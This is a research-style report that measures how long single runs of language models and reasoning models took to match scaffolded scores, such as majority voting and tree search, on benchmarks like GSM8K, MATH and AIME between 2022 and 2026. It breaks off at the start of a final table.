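# How long language models took to match their scaffolds in reasoning, 2022–2025

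## Scaffolds, single runs and reasoning models

A scaffold is a program that calls a language model several times on one problem and turns the outputs into one answer. From 2022 on, researchers used scaffolds to get far better results on mathematics, programming and puzzle tests than the same models got with a single answer. Some of these programs took a vote over many attempts. Others had a second model pick the best attempt, searched through partial solutions, or sent a draft back to the model for correction. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model. Reasoning models are language models that write a long stretch of reasoning before they answer, and they later matched or beat many of the scaffolded scores with one attempt per problem.

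That sequence matters to forecasters. If plain models regularly catch up with the scaffolded systems of a year or two earlier, scaffolded systems give a rough preview of what plain models will do later. Whether plain models do catch up depends partly on what counts as their own work, which needs to be defined.

### How a model writes an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a probability for every possible next token, given the text so far. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. The probability of a whole text is therefore a product, p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) and so on, where each token's probability depends on all the tokens before it. The software can pick the most probable token every time (greedy decoding) or draw at random according to the probabilities (sampling). Sampling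 makes repeated attempts at the same question differ. Without it, a vote over forty answers would count forty nearly identical answers.

In a single run, a language model writes from left to right and never deletes anything, so an early mistake stays in the text. *Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023) found that about 60% of attempts by OpenAI's GPT-4 at an arithmetic puzzle had already failed after the first step, roughly the first three words.

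A chain of thought is the intermediate reasoning that a model writes before its answer. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, give the example of a cafeteria that has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. A model that had to answer immediately wrote 27. When the prompt included a similar problem with a worked solution, the model correctly wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9. To test whether the reasoning helped or only the extra computation that goes with a longer text, Wei and colleagues had models write a row of dots in place of the steps. In another test, they put the reasoning after the answer. Both variants did about as well as no reasoning. At least for those models, the steps had to contain reasoning and come before the answer to help.

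In one call, a program sends the model a prompt, and the model generates text until it reaches a stopping point or a length limit. For example, in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) stopped their model Codex as soon as it began a new function or class, because it would otherwise have kept writing unrequested code. Nothing carries over from one call to the next unless a program copies it into the next prompt.

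### From many calls to one answer

Majority voting, also known as self-consistency, is one of the simplest scaffolds. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) prompted a model for a chain of thought, sampled 40 outputs, discarded the reasoning and returned the most common final answer. In their example, a question about selling eggs, two attempts reach $18 through different reasoning and another makes a mistake and gets a different answer, so the vote returns $18. They reasoned that correct solutions tend to agree on the final answer more than incorrect ones do.

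Unlike the attempts in a vote, those in a tree search depend on one another. Yao and colleagues asked GPT-4 to make 24 from four numbers, such as 4, 9, 10 and 13. In the first call, GPT-4 proposed possible opening moves, such as 13 − 9 = 4, which leaves 4, 4 and 10. In further calls, it rated each position as "sure", "maybe" or "impossible". The program kept the five best positions and repeated the process, for three rounds in all. GPT-4 wrote every proposal and rating, but the program decided which positions to keep. In a revision loop, the program instead pastes a failed answer, with some criticism of it, into the next prompt.

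In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), Davidson, Denain and colleagues use "scaffolding" more narrowly, for programs that structure a model's reasoning and pass information between copies of it. They put voting and reranking (returning the finished solution that a verifier scores highest) in a separate class, though they note that the classes overlap. The wide sense is more useful for a comparison with unaided models, since in all these cases something outside the model does part of the work.

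Davidson and colleagues estimate that tree search multiplies the cost of running the model by about 100, and that using a verifier to choose among 100 candidate solutions multiplies it by about 200. Even chain-of-thought prompting, which needs only one call, costs about ten times as much as having the model answer directly.

### The single run

A single run is one uninterrupted generation by one model, with reasoning of any length. No outside program chooses between alternatives, restarts the model or inserts text. A model that can execute code or search the web while reasoning does get outside help, so a report of its score has to mention the tools.

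With reasoning models, a single run could seriously compete with a scaffold. Developers train these models mainly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a first version of its model by rewarding correct final answers and the right format, without constraining the reasoning itself. As training went on, the outputs grew longer and began to contain checks, second thoughts and fresh starts. A single run can thus include an attempt, a test of it, a decision to drop it and another attempt, which is much of what a scaffold arranges from outside.

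A single run of a reasoning model can use about as many tokens as a scaffold that samples many answers from an ordinary model. On 366 problems from mathematics competitions held in 2024, Guo and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 wrote an average of 8,793 tokens of reasoning per problem, and more than 18,000 on the hardest problems. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model without reasoning training, averaged 711 tokens per answer. A vote over 16 GPT-4o answers would therefore use about 11,400 tokens, about 30% more than the average R1 run.

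A long reasoning run counts as a single run because the model organizes the work itself, however many tokens it uses. The model's training, rather than external code, determines what it retries and when it stops. Each token depends on everything before it, so a mistake the model notices can change what it does later in the run. In a sixteen-sample vote, each sample starts from scratch and cannot use what another has found. This difference matters when judging whether a scaffold's procedure has moved into the model. Comparing the methods' value for money also requires token counts.

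It also does not matter whether the reasoning is hidden, because hiding it changes only what the user sees. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) explains that users of o1 see a summary instead of the raw chain of thought. The company wanted to be able to monitor reasoning that it had not trained to please anyone, and it also cites user experience and competitive advantage. Hidden reasoning does make scores harder to check. Outsiders have to trust OpenAI that an o1 score came from one sample, whereas DeepSeek released R1 to the public, so anyone with the hardware can run it and count the samples.

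### What the scores count

Pass@1 is the share of problems a model solves with one sample. Pass@k is the share for which at least one of k samples is right. A majority-vote score is the share for which the most common answer among the samples is right. Developers often write this score as cons@64 when the vote is over 64 samples.

Pass@1, pass@10 and majority voting can give very different scores. If a model solves a problem in one of ten attempts on average, that problem adds 0.1 to the expected number solved under pass@1. It adds 0.65 under pass@10, because ten independent attempts have about a 65% chance of at least one success. Under a large majority vote it will probably add nothing if the wrong attempts favour one particular answer. Chen and colleagues point out that pass@k amounts to letting an oracle that already has the tests pick the best sample. No user has such an oracle, but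 pass@k is a useful upper bound because a verifier cannot pick a correct solution that is not among the samples.

Evaluators often run a model many times even to measure pass@1. Guo and colleagues took 64 samples for each problem on one mathematics exam and averaged the scores, because a single sample is noisy. The average is still a single-run score because they did not combine the answers. OpenAI reported o1's results on the same exam with one sample, with a vote over 64 samples, and with a learned scoring function choosing from 1,000. Only the one-sample result measures the model without a scaffold.

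### The tests

Nine tests supply most of the scores in this history.

| Test | Task | What counts |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Grade-school word problems in mathematics | The final number |
| MATH | Problems from high-school mathematics competitions | The final answer |
| AIME | A 15-problem exam for the strongest US high-school students, and a qualifier for the USA Mathematical Olympiad | The final number |
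| HumanEval | 164 short Python functions to write from a description | Passing all unit tests, 7.7 per problem on average |
| Game of 24 | Making 24 from four numbers, using each once, with basic arithmetic | A valid equation |
| Codeforces | Programming contests on the website of that name | A chess-style Elo rating, or a rank among human contestants |
| International Olympiad in Informatics | Six algorithmic problems in ten hours, with up to 50 submissions each | Points |
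| ARC-AGI | Puzzles that call for inferring a rule from a few coloured grids and applying it to a new one | The exact output grid |
| MedQA | Multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams | The right option |

These benchmarks all have answers that a program can check, which made them convenient for scaffolds and, later, for reinforcement learning. Some stopped distinguishing the best models sooner than others. By September 2024, OpenAI considered GSM8K and MATH too easy for this purpose. Test problems can also leak into training data. Chen and colleagues wrote HumanEval by hand because the public code they used to train Codex already contained solutions to many existing exercises.

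### From 2022 to late 2026

- **January 2022:** chain-of-thought prompting.
- **March 2022:** self-consistency, the majority vote over sampled answers.
- **March 2023:** Reflexion, a loop in which a model comments on its failed attempt and tries again with the comment in its prompt.
- **May 2023:** Tree of Thoughts.
- **September 2024:** o1.
- **January 2025:** DeepSeek-R1, which came with a published account of its training.

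Single runs have since become very long. Journal du Net's *GPT-6 Astra vs Claude Fable 5.1* compares two models that OpenAI and Anthropic launched in September 2026. Both can take in about a million tokens and write up to 128,000 in one output, and both score 90% or more on ARC-AGI-2, the successor to the original ARC-AGI. But companies now compare their models mostly on agent tasks. An agent is a model that a program calls in a loop. The program carries out the commands the model writes and returns the results, so by the definitions above even a lone agent has a scaffold. The November scores in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* are mostly for agent tasks, with Anthropic's newer Claude Fable 5.2 ahead in coding and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon ahead in business workflows.

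Agents also work in teams, and the scaffolds for these teams have grown very large. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) presented the first complete computer-checked proof of that theorem, which a team of agents wrote in 11 days. Early attempts had failed because the agents lost track of the project, and a specialized platform for dividing up proofs solved the problem. Two months later, 1,000 agents running an early version of Claude Fable 5.2 reproduced the proof in 28.7 hours without the platform, using a shared database and other general tools (Martin, 2026, *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*). A better model seems to have made one piece of scaffolding unnecessary. However, the comparison is imperfect because the second team started with 47 lemmas that the first had proved, and its structure of one lead and 999 helpers is itself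 a large scaffold.

How much such teams add is disputed. Naam, in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, notes that OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem with around 10,000 agents in 88 hours, but argues that extra agents mostly add speed and that their benefit on harder problems soon levels off. Smaller controlled experiments partly support him. The Decoder's *New Stanford study reveals when teaming up AI agents is worth the compute* reports that a single agent nearly always did at least as well as a team with the same computing budget on two reasoning tests, although teams coped better with badly corrupted text. That study used models from 2025, so its numbers may not hold for current ones. The Decoder's *More AI agents isn't always better, new Google and MIT study finds* describes 180 experiments in which teams gained as much as 81% on financial analysis that splits into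 independent parts, but lost 39 to 70% on planning tasks where each step depends on the last.

The older and smaller scaffolds of 2022 to 2025 are a better place to look for a pattern, because single runs have had time to match them. How long did it take for a single run to equal a published scaffolded score on the same test? How much of the scaffold's gain did the model itself acquire? A later model may beat an old score because it was trained to do the scaffold's work, or only because it is better at everything, and in either case the same scaffold might still improve it. What can a forecaster conclude from an impressive new scaffolded result about when a model will match it alone?

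## How to measure the lag

The lag is the time between a published scaffolded score and the first single run that equals it on the same test:

lag = date of the first matching single run − date of the scaffolded result

Deciding whose single run counts is harder than subtracting the dates, and different choices can give very different lags for the same scaffold.

### Whose run has to match

If a match by any model counts, the lag is the time until some model without a scaffold matched the scaffolded one. This version needs only public scores, so it is often the only one available for older results. But the matching model may be much larger than the one inside the scaffold, in which case the lag reveals little about the scaffold.

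Counting only the same developer's next model removes some of these differences, but it makes the lag depend on one company's release schedule. A stricter method counts only models made by further training the same base weights, the numbers that make up a model after its initial training on text. This comes closest to measuring absorption, because the model's size and original data stay fixed. Outsiders can use this method only where a developer publishes the weights or describes the training.

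The last version allows any model, but only if it uses equal resources per question, so it must also define which resource to hold equal. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) lists six options: reasoning tokens, total tokens, money, time, the number of independent samples, and calls to outside tools. Two methods can use the same amount of one resource and different amounts of another. For example, the samples in a vote can run in parallel, so a vote can finish sooner than one long reasoning run with the same number of tokens. And because prices fall, it will be easier for a later model to match a scaffold when dollars are held equal than when tokens are.

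A single run and the scaffold don't need to use exactly the same number of tokens. If the run equals the scaffolded score with no more tokens than the scaffold used, it has matched the scaffold within the same token budget. If it falls short with at least as many tokens, that run has failed to match. The comparison is inconclusive only when the run equals the score with more tokens or falls short with fewer.

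### What counts as a match, and when

Scores are noisy, so any measure of the lag needs a rule for whether a near miss counts as catching up. The research group Epoch AI measured how far models with downloadable weights trail the best closed models on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many tests. From January to May 2026, the average lag was four months if a model counted as caught up once the older closed model was no longer significantly better, and six months if the later model had to score higher.

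On small tests the noise can be larger than the gains under study. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) reports running nine small reasoning models 20 times each on three mathematics tests, changing only the random seed. Scores had a standard deviation of 5 to 15 points. The 2024 AIME set has only 30 problems, so one extra correct answer adds 3.3 points. If many models are run once each on such a test, the first to reach a given score was probably lucky, and the measured lag is too short. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend averaging at least ten runs.

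The lag also depends on which date one uses for a model. Epoch AI lists 20 December 2024 as the publication date of OpenAI's o3 and 16 April 2025 as its release date, so any lag that ends with o3 can differ by almost four months.

### Transfer fraction and residual gain

A lag gives no credit for a near miss, and it ends the moment a model matches. Two other measures fill these gaps. The transfer fraction is the share of the scaffold's original gain that a later model shows in a single run:

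transfer fraction = (later single score − earlier single score) / (earlier scaffolded score − earlier single score)

The residual gain is what the same scaffold still adds to the later model. It can be a number of points or, often more usefully, the share of remaining errors that the scaffold removes:

residual gain = (scaffolded score − single score) / (100 − single score)

In an invented example, model A scores 50 alone and 70 with a scaffold that calls it 64 times. Nine months later, model B scores 66 alone and 78 with the same scaffold.

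| Invented model | Alone | With 64 calls | Gain in points | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 70 | 20 | 20/50 = 40% |
| B, nine months later | 66 | 78 | 12 | 12/34 = 35% |

The transfer fraction is (66 − 50) / (70 − 50) = 0.8. B's score of 66 is still below 70, so the lag is known only to exceed nine months. The scaffold removes 35% of B's errors, compared with 40% of A's. Its gain fell from 20 points to 12 mostly because B makes fewer errors to begin with.

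The transfer fraction counts any improvement, whatever caused it, so a value of 0.8 does not mean that B learned 80% of the scaffold's procedure. The fraction can even exceed 1. A later model that scored 75 alone would get 1.25. In this example the scaffold works almost as well on B as on A, which suggests overtaking more than absorption, because the scaffold would probably add less if B had learned to do its work. The fraction becomes unstable when the original gain is small. If the scaffold had lifted A only from 50 to 54, an error of three points in A's single score could move the result from near 1 to near 0.

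*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) provides a reason to measure the residual gain for each model instead of assuming that it declines as models get stronger. Starace preregistered the prediction that stronger models would need scaffolds less, but the results did not support it. The experiment ran five models with three scaffolds on assistant tasks that involve web browsing and reading files. The largest difference between the best and worst scaffold was 28 points, on the harder tasks, for Claude Opus 4.7, the strongest of the three Anthropic models. That figure excludes runs that a software fault affected, and counting failed runs as wrong answers halves it to 14. The experiment has no single-run score to put into the formula, because all three scaffolds were agent programs, one of them with a different set of tools, and Starace left the models' reasoning modes off.

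### Distorted dates

A public lag can end only when a developer announces or releases a model. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, GPT-5.1 fourteen weeks later and GPT-5.2 four weeks after that. If OpenAI had a matching model the day after GPT-5 came out, the public might not have learned of it for up to fourteen weeks.

Companies also hold finished models back. According to Redwood Research's *How useful is the information you get*, OpenAI finished GPT-4's initial training about seven months before release and kept o1 secret for ten months. Redwood Research thinks competition has since shortened these delays, but exceptions remain. Acharya and Delaney point out in *The Hidden AI Frontier* that when GPT-5 launched, the public still had months to wait for an OpenAI model that had reached gold-medal level in a leading mathematics competition.

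Such delays make lags too long. Slow academic publishing has the opposite effect, because a scaffold paper may appear when newer models have already caught up with its results. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, identified 18,574 papers that evaluate language models. Among those they could score, the median paper tested models 10.45 ECI points behind the best available at the time. That is about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released nine months apart. A scaffold built on such an old model could have a zero or negative lag on the day its paper is published. How often this happens is uncertain, because the audit covered medicine, law, education and other applied fields, where scaffolds are not the main subject, and Gringras and Salahshoor had to estimate the date of testing in most cases. Among the 746 papers that stated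 the date and tested a model with an ECI score, the median gap was only 3.52 points.

Some scaffolds still have no match, and leaving them out makes the average lag too short. A median that includes them is safer. Suppose three scaffolds had lags of 6, 12 and 18 months, and two more have gone unmatched for 30 months. The average of the three completed lags is 12 months, but the median of all five is 18 months, however long the last two take to be matched.

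### Distorted scores

Failed scaffolds mostly go unreported. Evidence from other fields suggests how strong this bias can be. McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, studied papers that apply machine learning to partial differential equations, such as those for fluid flow. Of 232 abstracts that mentioned results, 220 mentioned only positive ones and none mentioned only negative ones. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) cites a comparison in psychology, where 96% of ordinary papers reported a positive result, compared with 44% of papers that journals had agreed to publish whatever the outcome. If scaffold research is similar, the known lags describe only successful scaffolds. Luck also inflated some of those scaffolds' published scores, which later models then took longer to match.

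Weak baselines can also make a scaffold look more useful than it is. In *PACE*, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi examined nine studies of systems in which several agents communicate. The agents beat a single greedy answer in 123 comparisons, but in 53 of these the advantage vanished when the baseline could also draw several samples. In one of the nine studies, Choi and colleagues had five agents debate their answers. Debate raised average accuracy from 67.0% for a single run to 71.5%, but a simple vote over five answers reached 74.7%.

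A weak baseline doesn't affect the lag, but it changes the other two measures. Suppose a better prompt would have raised model A's score without the scaffold from 50 to 58. The transfer fraction then falls from 0.8 to 8/12, or 0.67. The scaffold now removes only 29% of A's errors (12 of 42), so its effect appears to grow from A to B instead of shrinking.

Scaffolds also tend to have larger budgets. In the Stanford result described earlier, a single agent nearly always does at least as well as a team with the same budget. Tran and Kiela (2026) offer a theoretical reason for this in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*. If C is everything a single agent can see and M is a message computed from C, M cannot contain more information about the correct answer Y than C does: I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M). They assume that the agent uses its context perfectly, and they expect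 teams to become competitive when the agent does not.

If the same model does as well as the scaffold when given a longer run, the lag at equal compute is zero. This was true of the reasoning models in the Stanford experiment. It is less clear for the ordinary models of 2022, which were not trained to use thousands of extra tokens.

Finally, a test can become too easy. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a test saturated when the top models score near its ceiling and their scores are too close to tell apart. Their index is exp(−R²), where R is the gap between the best and fifth-best scores divided by its standard error, so the index approaches 1 as the gap closes. Of 60 tests, 29 scored 0.7 or more, which counts as high or very high saturation. That count depends heavily on how they handled test size. To keep the largest tests from dominating, they treated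 a test with n questions as if it had only √n. When they used n itself, the ranking of the tests barely changed, but only 18% of them stayed in the same category.

A scaffold can add at most five points on a test where a model already scores 95, so the gain in points has to shrink as scores approach 100. The share of errors removed is a fairer measure, but better reasoning cannot remove errors caused by a wrong answer key. Akhtar and colleagues found documented quality problems, including wrong answer keys, in 40 of the 60 tests.

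### Training on the test task

Developers can also raise a score by training a model on the kind of problem a test contains. This differs from leaking the test questions into the training data and is not cheating, but it can shorten a lag a great deal. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) showed this with two popular tests, GSM8K and the multiple-choice knowledge test MMLU.

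They took 56 base models, with 70 million to 70 billion parameters, and divided them into those trained before and after November 2023. Around then, developers began to report practices such as mixing instructions and worked answers into the initial training data. To compare old and new models fairly, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues fitted this equation:

A = α · max(0, log C − c) + θN + r + ε

A is accuracy, C is pretraining compute, and c is the level of compute at which accuracy starts to rise above r, the accuracy from guessing. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, and ε is noise. The main quantity is θ, the advantage of newer models at equal compute, which was 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

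Then they trained every model further on the same data, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The newer models' advantage fell to about half a point on both tests and was no longer statistically significant. Older models gained far more from the extra training, presumably because the newer ones had already had plenty of similar training.

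Two further experiments support this explanation. In the first, only the older models got extra training, and they gained 9 points on MMLU and 22 on GSM8K, similar to the newer models' lead. The second used ARC and HellaSwag, two tests on which newer models had no lead. These tests normally score a model by which answer it gives the highest probability as a continuation of the text. Rewriting the same questions as multiple choice with lettered options gave newer models a lead of 11 to 12 points. Memorized answers would have helped in either format, so the newer models had probably become better at multiple choice itself.

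GSM8K lags are therefore hard to interpret. The analyst firm RedMonk (2026) estimates that models effectively solved GSM8K within 16 months of GPT-3.5's result in December 2022, a period that spans the November 2023 divide. If the test in the invented example were GSM8K, model B's 16-point lead over A would be smaller than the 19 points that newer models gained on average without any extra computation. Training on a few hundred thousand practice problems might have raised A to B's score, and perhaps to the scaffolded score of 70. The lag would then mostly measure how long developers took to train models on such problems, and a high transfer fraction would not be evidence that B had learned to search or to check its work.

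The finding only partly holds on harder tests. On the hardest MATH problems the newer models' lead fell only from 1.6 to 1.3 points, and on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, from 3.6 to 2.4. The practice problems resembled these tests less closely, so better-matched practice might have reduced the lead further. The study also predates the spread of reasoning models. Their reinforcement learning relies heavily on mathematics and programming problems with checkable answers, which is arguably training on the test task on a much larger scale.

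Whether to correct the lag for training on the task depends on the forecast. The raw lag is suitable for predicting when a plain model will match a scaffold on a task that developers already train for, because the forecast should include the effect of that training. For a task that developers have so far ignored, a lag measured on GSM8K is probably too short. A fairer comparison would give the older and newer models the same practice before testing either.

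## Majority voting over sampled answers

Majority voting is a good first case for these measures because it needs no second model or extra training. Researchers have also tried it on ordinary models, a model that Google trained on its own majority-vote answers, and reasoning models.

### Why a vote can beat a single answer

For arithmetic problems, Wang and colleagues put eight worked examples in the prompt. They compared the most common answer among 40 samples with the answer from greedy decoding, which produces a single line of reasoning.

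The most probable line of reasoning does not always lead to the most probable answer. The probability of an answer a to a question x is a sum over every line of reasoning r that ends in it:

p(a | x) = Σᵣ p(r, a | x)

There are too many lines of reasoning to list, but the share of samples that give an answer estimates the total probability of all the lines that lead to it. An answer that many different solutions reach can win the vote even if each of those solutions is unlikely.

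Majority voting picks the most common answer, so the right answer can win with less than half the votes. Suppose a model gets each of two problems right 40% of the time. On the first, it gives six different wrong answers, each 10% of the time, so a vote over many samples will almost always pick the right answer. On the second, it gives the same wrong answer 50% of the time, and a large vote will usually pick that answer instead.

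| Invented problem | One sample is right | A vote over 40 is right | A vote over 400 is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered mistakes | 40% | about 99% | almost 100% |
| One tempting mistake | 40% | about 25% | about 2% |

On the first problem, the right answer gets about 16 of 40 votes and each wrong one gets about 4. On the second, the wrong answer usually wins, and taking more samples makes that more likely.

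*Reasoning Planning for Language Models* (2025) puts bounds on both cases. Let p₁ be the probability of the right answer, pₖ that of wrong answer k, and N the number of samples. If the right answer is the likeliest, the vote finds it with a probability of at least

1 − Σₖ exp(−N(√p₁ − √pₖ)²)

If some wrong answer k is more likely than the right one, the probability that the vote is right is below exp(−N(√pₖ − √p₁)²). For the first invented problem, the bound guarantees 89% at 40 samples, so it is fairly loose. *Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) proves that, with enough samples, the vote settles on the model's most probable answer, whether or not it is right. The best score a vote can reach on a test is therefore the share of problems on which that answer is right.

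In practice, voting gets close to this ceiling quickly. Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022), in *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, tested Minerva, a version of Google's PaLM further trained on mathematical and scientific text. Voting reached 97% of its eventual accuracy with 16 samples on GSM8K and 64 on MATH. Pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if any of k samples is correct, kept rising with more samples. On MATH, the 62-billion-parameter Minerva scored 27.6% with one sample per problem and 43.4% with a vote over 256 samples, but its pass@256 was 84.5%. Some of the correct answers came from faulty reasoning. Excluding those, Lewkowycz and colleagues estimated pass@256 at above 68%, so on about a quarter of the problems the model had produced a sound solution but the vote selected a wrong answer.

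Voting also depends on the samples differing from one another. Wang and colleagues tested this with LaMDA, an older Google model that scored 17.1% on GSM8K without voting. A vote over ten samples raised that to 24.3%. When they instead shuffled the examples in the prompt ten times and took a greedy answer each time, the vote reached only 19.6%. When the model wrote bare equations instead of sentences, voting over 40 samples raised its score only from 5.0% to 6.5%. Wang and colleagues think such short solutions leave little room for variety.

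### The results of 2022

Majority voting over 40 sampled answers raised the GSM8K accuracy of PaLM 540B, the largest PaLM model, from 56.5% to 74.4%, cutting its errors by 41%. This beat the best earlier result, which had required a fine-tuned model and a trained verifier. The 74.4% is an average over ten runs with a standard deviation below half a point, so little of the gain is due to chance.

Voting removed a smaller share of errors on most other tests. On AQuA, a set of multiple-choice algebra questions, it raised PaLM's score from 35.8% to 48.3%, removing 19% of its errors. On StrategyQA, whose yes-or-no questions require several facts, the score rose from 75.3% to 81.6%, removing 26%. LaMDA gained 10.6 points on GSM8K with 40 samples, but it made so many errors that this removed only 13% of them. A weak model often repeats the same wrong answer, or gives the right one too rarely for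 it to win the vote.

In June 2022 the largest Minerva model gained even more from majority voting. Its accuracy rose from 58.8% to 78.5% on GSM8K with 40 samples, and from 33.6% to 50.3% on MATH with 64 samples.

### A model trained on its own votes

Wang and colleagues had suggested voting as a way to collect good reasoning from a model. Seven months later, Huang, Gu and colleagues (2022), at Google and the University of Illinois, did this with the same PaLM model in *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve*. They took the questions from GSM8K's training set without the answers, sampled 32 solutions to each, and fine-tuned PaLM on every solution that ended in the most common answer to its question.

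The method works without correct labels because agreement is a fairly good sign of accuracy. The more samples agreed on an answer, the more often it was right. When the winning answer was wrong, it tended to have fewer votes, so it contributed fewer solutions to the training data.

The tuned model scored 73.5% on the GSM8K test questions with one greedy chain of thought. The transfer fraction is (73.5 − 56.5) / (74.4 − 56.5) = 0.95. The remaining gap of 0.9 points is smaller than the standard error of each score, which is about 1.2 points on 1,319 questions. If a statistical tie counts as a match, the lag is seven months. This is the strictest version of the lag because it compares the same base model before and after tuning. The single chain used roughly a fortieth of the tokens that majority voting used.

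Part of the gain could come from familiarity with GSM8K rather than absorption, because the tuned model had trained on questions written for the same test. Huang and colleagues ran two further experiments that help to separate the two. In one, they gave PaLM only ten real GSM8K questions and had it generate the rest of its training questions. In the other, they tuned one model on questions from six tests together and evaluated it on tests outside that set. Combining those scores with Wang and colleagues' voting results gives a transfer fraction for three more tests, including SVAMP, another set of arithmetic word problems.

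| Test | PaLM alone | PaLM with voting | Tuned PaLM alone | Transfer fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, after practice on its own training questions | 56.5 | 74.4 | 73.5 | 0.95 |
| GSM8K, after practice on questions PaLM wrote | 56.5 | 74.4 | 66.2 | 0.54 |
| SVAMP, no practice | 79.0 | 86.6 | 82.8 | 0.50 |
| StrategyQA, no practice | 75.3 | 81.6 | 77.8 | 0.40 |
| AQuA, no practice | 35.8 | 48.3 | 39.0 | 0.26 |

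The 0.95 is thus the most favourable figure. On tests without practice questions, the single run achieved between a quarter and a half of the vote's gain. That is still a real transfer, since nobody gave the model any correct answers, but it is a much weaker basis for predicting results on a new kind of task.

The reasoning in the training data mattered too. When Huang and colleagues trained PaLM on the majority-vote answers without the reasoning that led to them, it reached only 61.6% on GSM8K.

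Voting still raised the tuned model's score, from 73.5% to 82.1%. It removed 32% of the model's errors, compared with 41% for the original. The training must have changed which answer was the most common on many questions, because the voted score rose by almost eight points. If PaLM had only learned to give its original most common answer every time, a single run would have scored about 74.4%, and voting could not have improved on that. Huang and colleagues had to sample the tuned model more randomly to get the best results from voting, which they attribute to a narrower distribution of outputs. Voting over five samples from the tuned model beat voting over 32 from the original.

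### When general models caught up

GPT-4 appears to have been the first general model to beat PaLM's majority-vote score of 74.4% on GSM8K in a single run. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) reports 92.0% in March 2023, twelve months after PaLM's vote. The best earlier result it lists for a model given only a few examples in its prompt is Minerva's 58.8%. A later version of Codex came closer, reaching 66.6% with greedy decoding and long worked examples in its prompt in *Complexity-Based Prompting for Multi-Step Reasoning* (2022).

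DeepMind had a stronger system in November 2022. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter model on GSM8K and reduced the error rate to 12.7%. The system was specialized rather than general, and all the paper's main results combine 96 samples, by voting or with a verifier, instead of using a single run.

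GPT-4 scored far above PaLM's majority vote and appears to have overtaken it. The formula would give a transfer fraction of almost 2. However, OpenAI had included part of GSM8K's training set in GPT-4's initial training data, so the model had trained on the kind of problem it was tested on. OpenAI did not disclose GPT-4's size, so outsiders cannot work out whether one GPT-4 answer took less computation than 40 PaLM answers.

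The same release also ended the lags for later voted scores on GSM8K. The lag was nine months for Minerva's 78.5%, and five months for both the Codex model's 82.6%, from October 2022, and the tuned PaLM's 82.1%. The lags shrank because these scaffolds came out closer to GPT-4's release, not because they were easier to match, so the four lags amount to one observation about when OpenAI launched a much better model.

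The result was much closer on MATH. GPT-4 scored 42.5% with an ordinary chain-of-thought prompt, below Minerva's voted 50.3%. *Progressive-Hint Prompting Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models* (April 2023) reports that more complex worked examples raised GPT-4's score to 50.36%, a lead of three problems out of 5,000. *Cumulative Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2023) reports 48.8% for the same kind of prompt on a subset of 500 problems. The lag was therefore about ten months if a tie counts. GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, scored 60.3%, so a clear win took at most 23 months.

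The match therefore depended on the prompt as well as the model. Minerva scored 33.6% with a fixed prompt of four examples, which Lewkowycz and colleagues picked at random from training problems whose solutions were not too long. A better prompt might have raised that score too.

### Voting on reasoning models

Majority voting added about nine points to reasoning models' scores on the 2024 AIME, even though these models can try several approaches within one run. OpenAI found that o1 rose from 74.4% with one sample to 83.3% with a vote over 64. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the version of R1 that learned from rewards alone, rose from 77.9% to 86.7%, apparently with a vote over 16 samples.

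The set has 30 problems, so these scores mean that o1's most common answer was right on 25 of them, while a single run solved 22.3 on average. For R1-Zero the numbers are 26 and 23.4. Voting helped on a few problems that each model often solved but sometimes got wrong. It could not help when the most common answer was wrong, which happened on five problems for o1 and four for R1-Zero. OpenAI reached 93% with o1 by using a learned scoring function to choose among 1,000 samples, so o1 must have occasionally found the right answer to some of those five.

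The finished DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.8% in a single run in January 2025, below the voted scores of both o1 and R1-Zero. The models most likely to have matched those scores first are OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini and DeepSeek's May 2025 update of R1. The lag for o1's vote would be three to eight months, depending on which model came first and whether an announcement counts. R1-Zero's lag could be negative, since OpenAI announced o3 a month before DeepSeek published R1-Zero's voted score. The lag for o1-preview, the early version of o1 that OpenAI released to the public, was zero, because it scored 56.7% with a vote over 64 samples and OpenAI published o1's single-run score of 74.4% on the same day.

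The share of errors removed makes it possible to compare the models roughly, although the tests and sample counts differ.

| Model | Test | Samples | Alone | With voting | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
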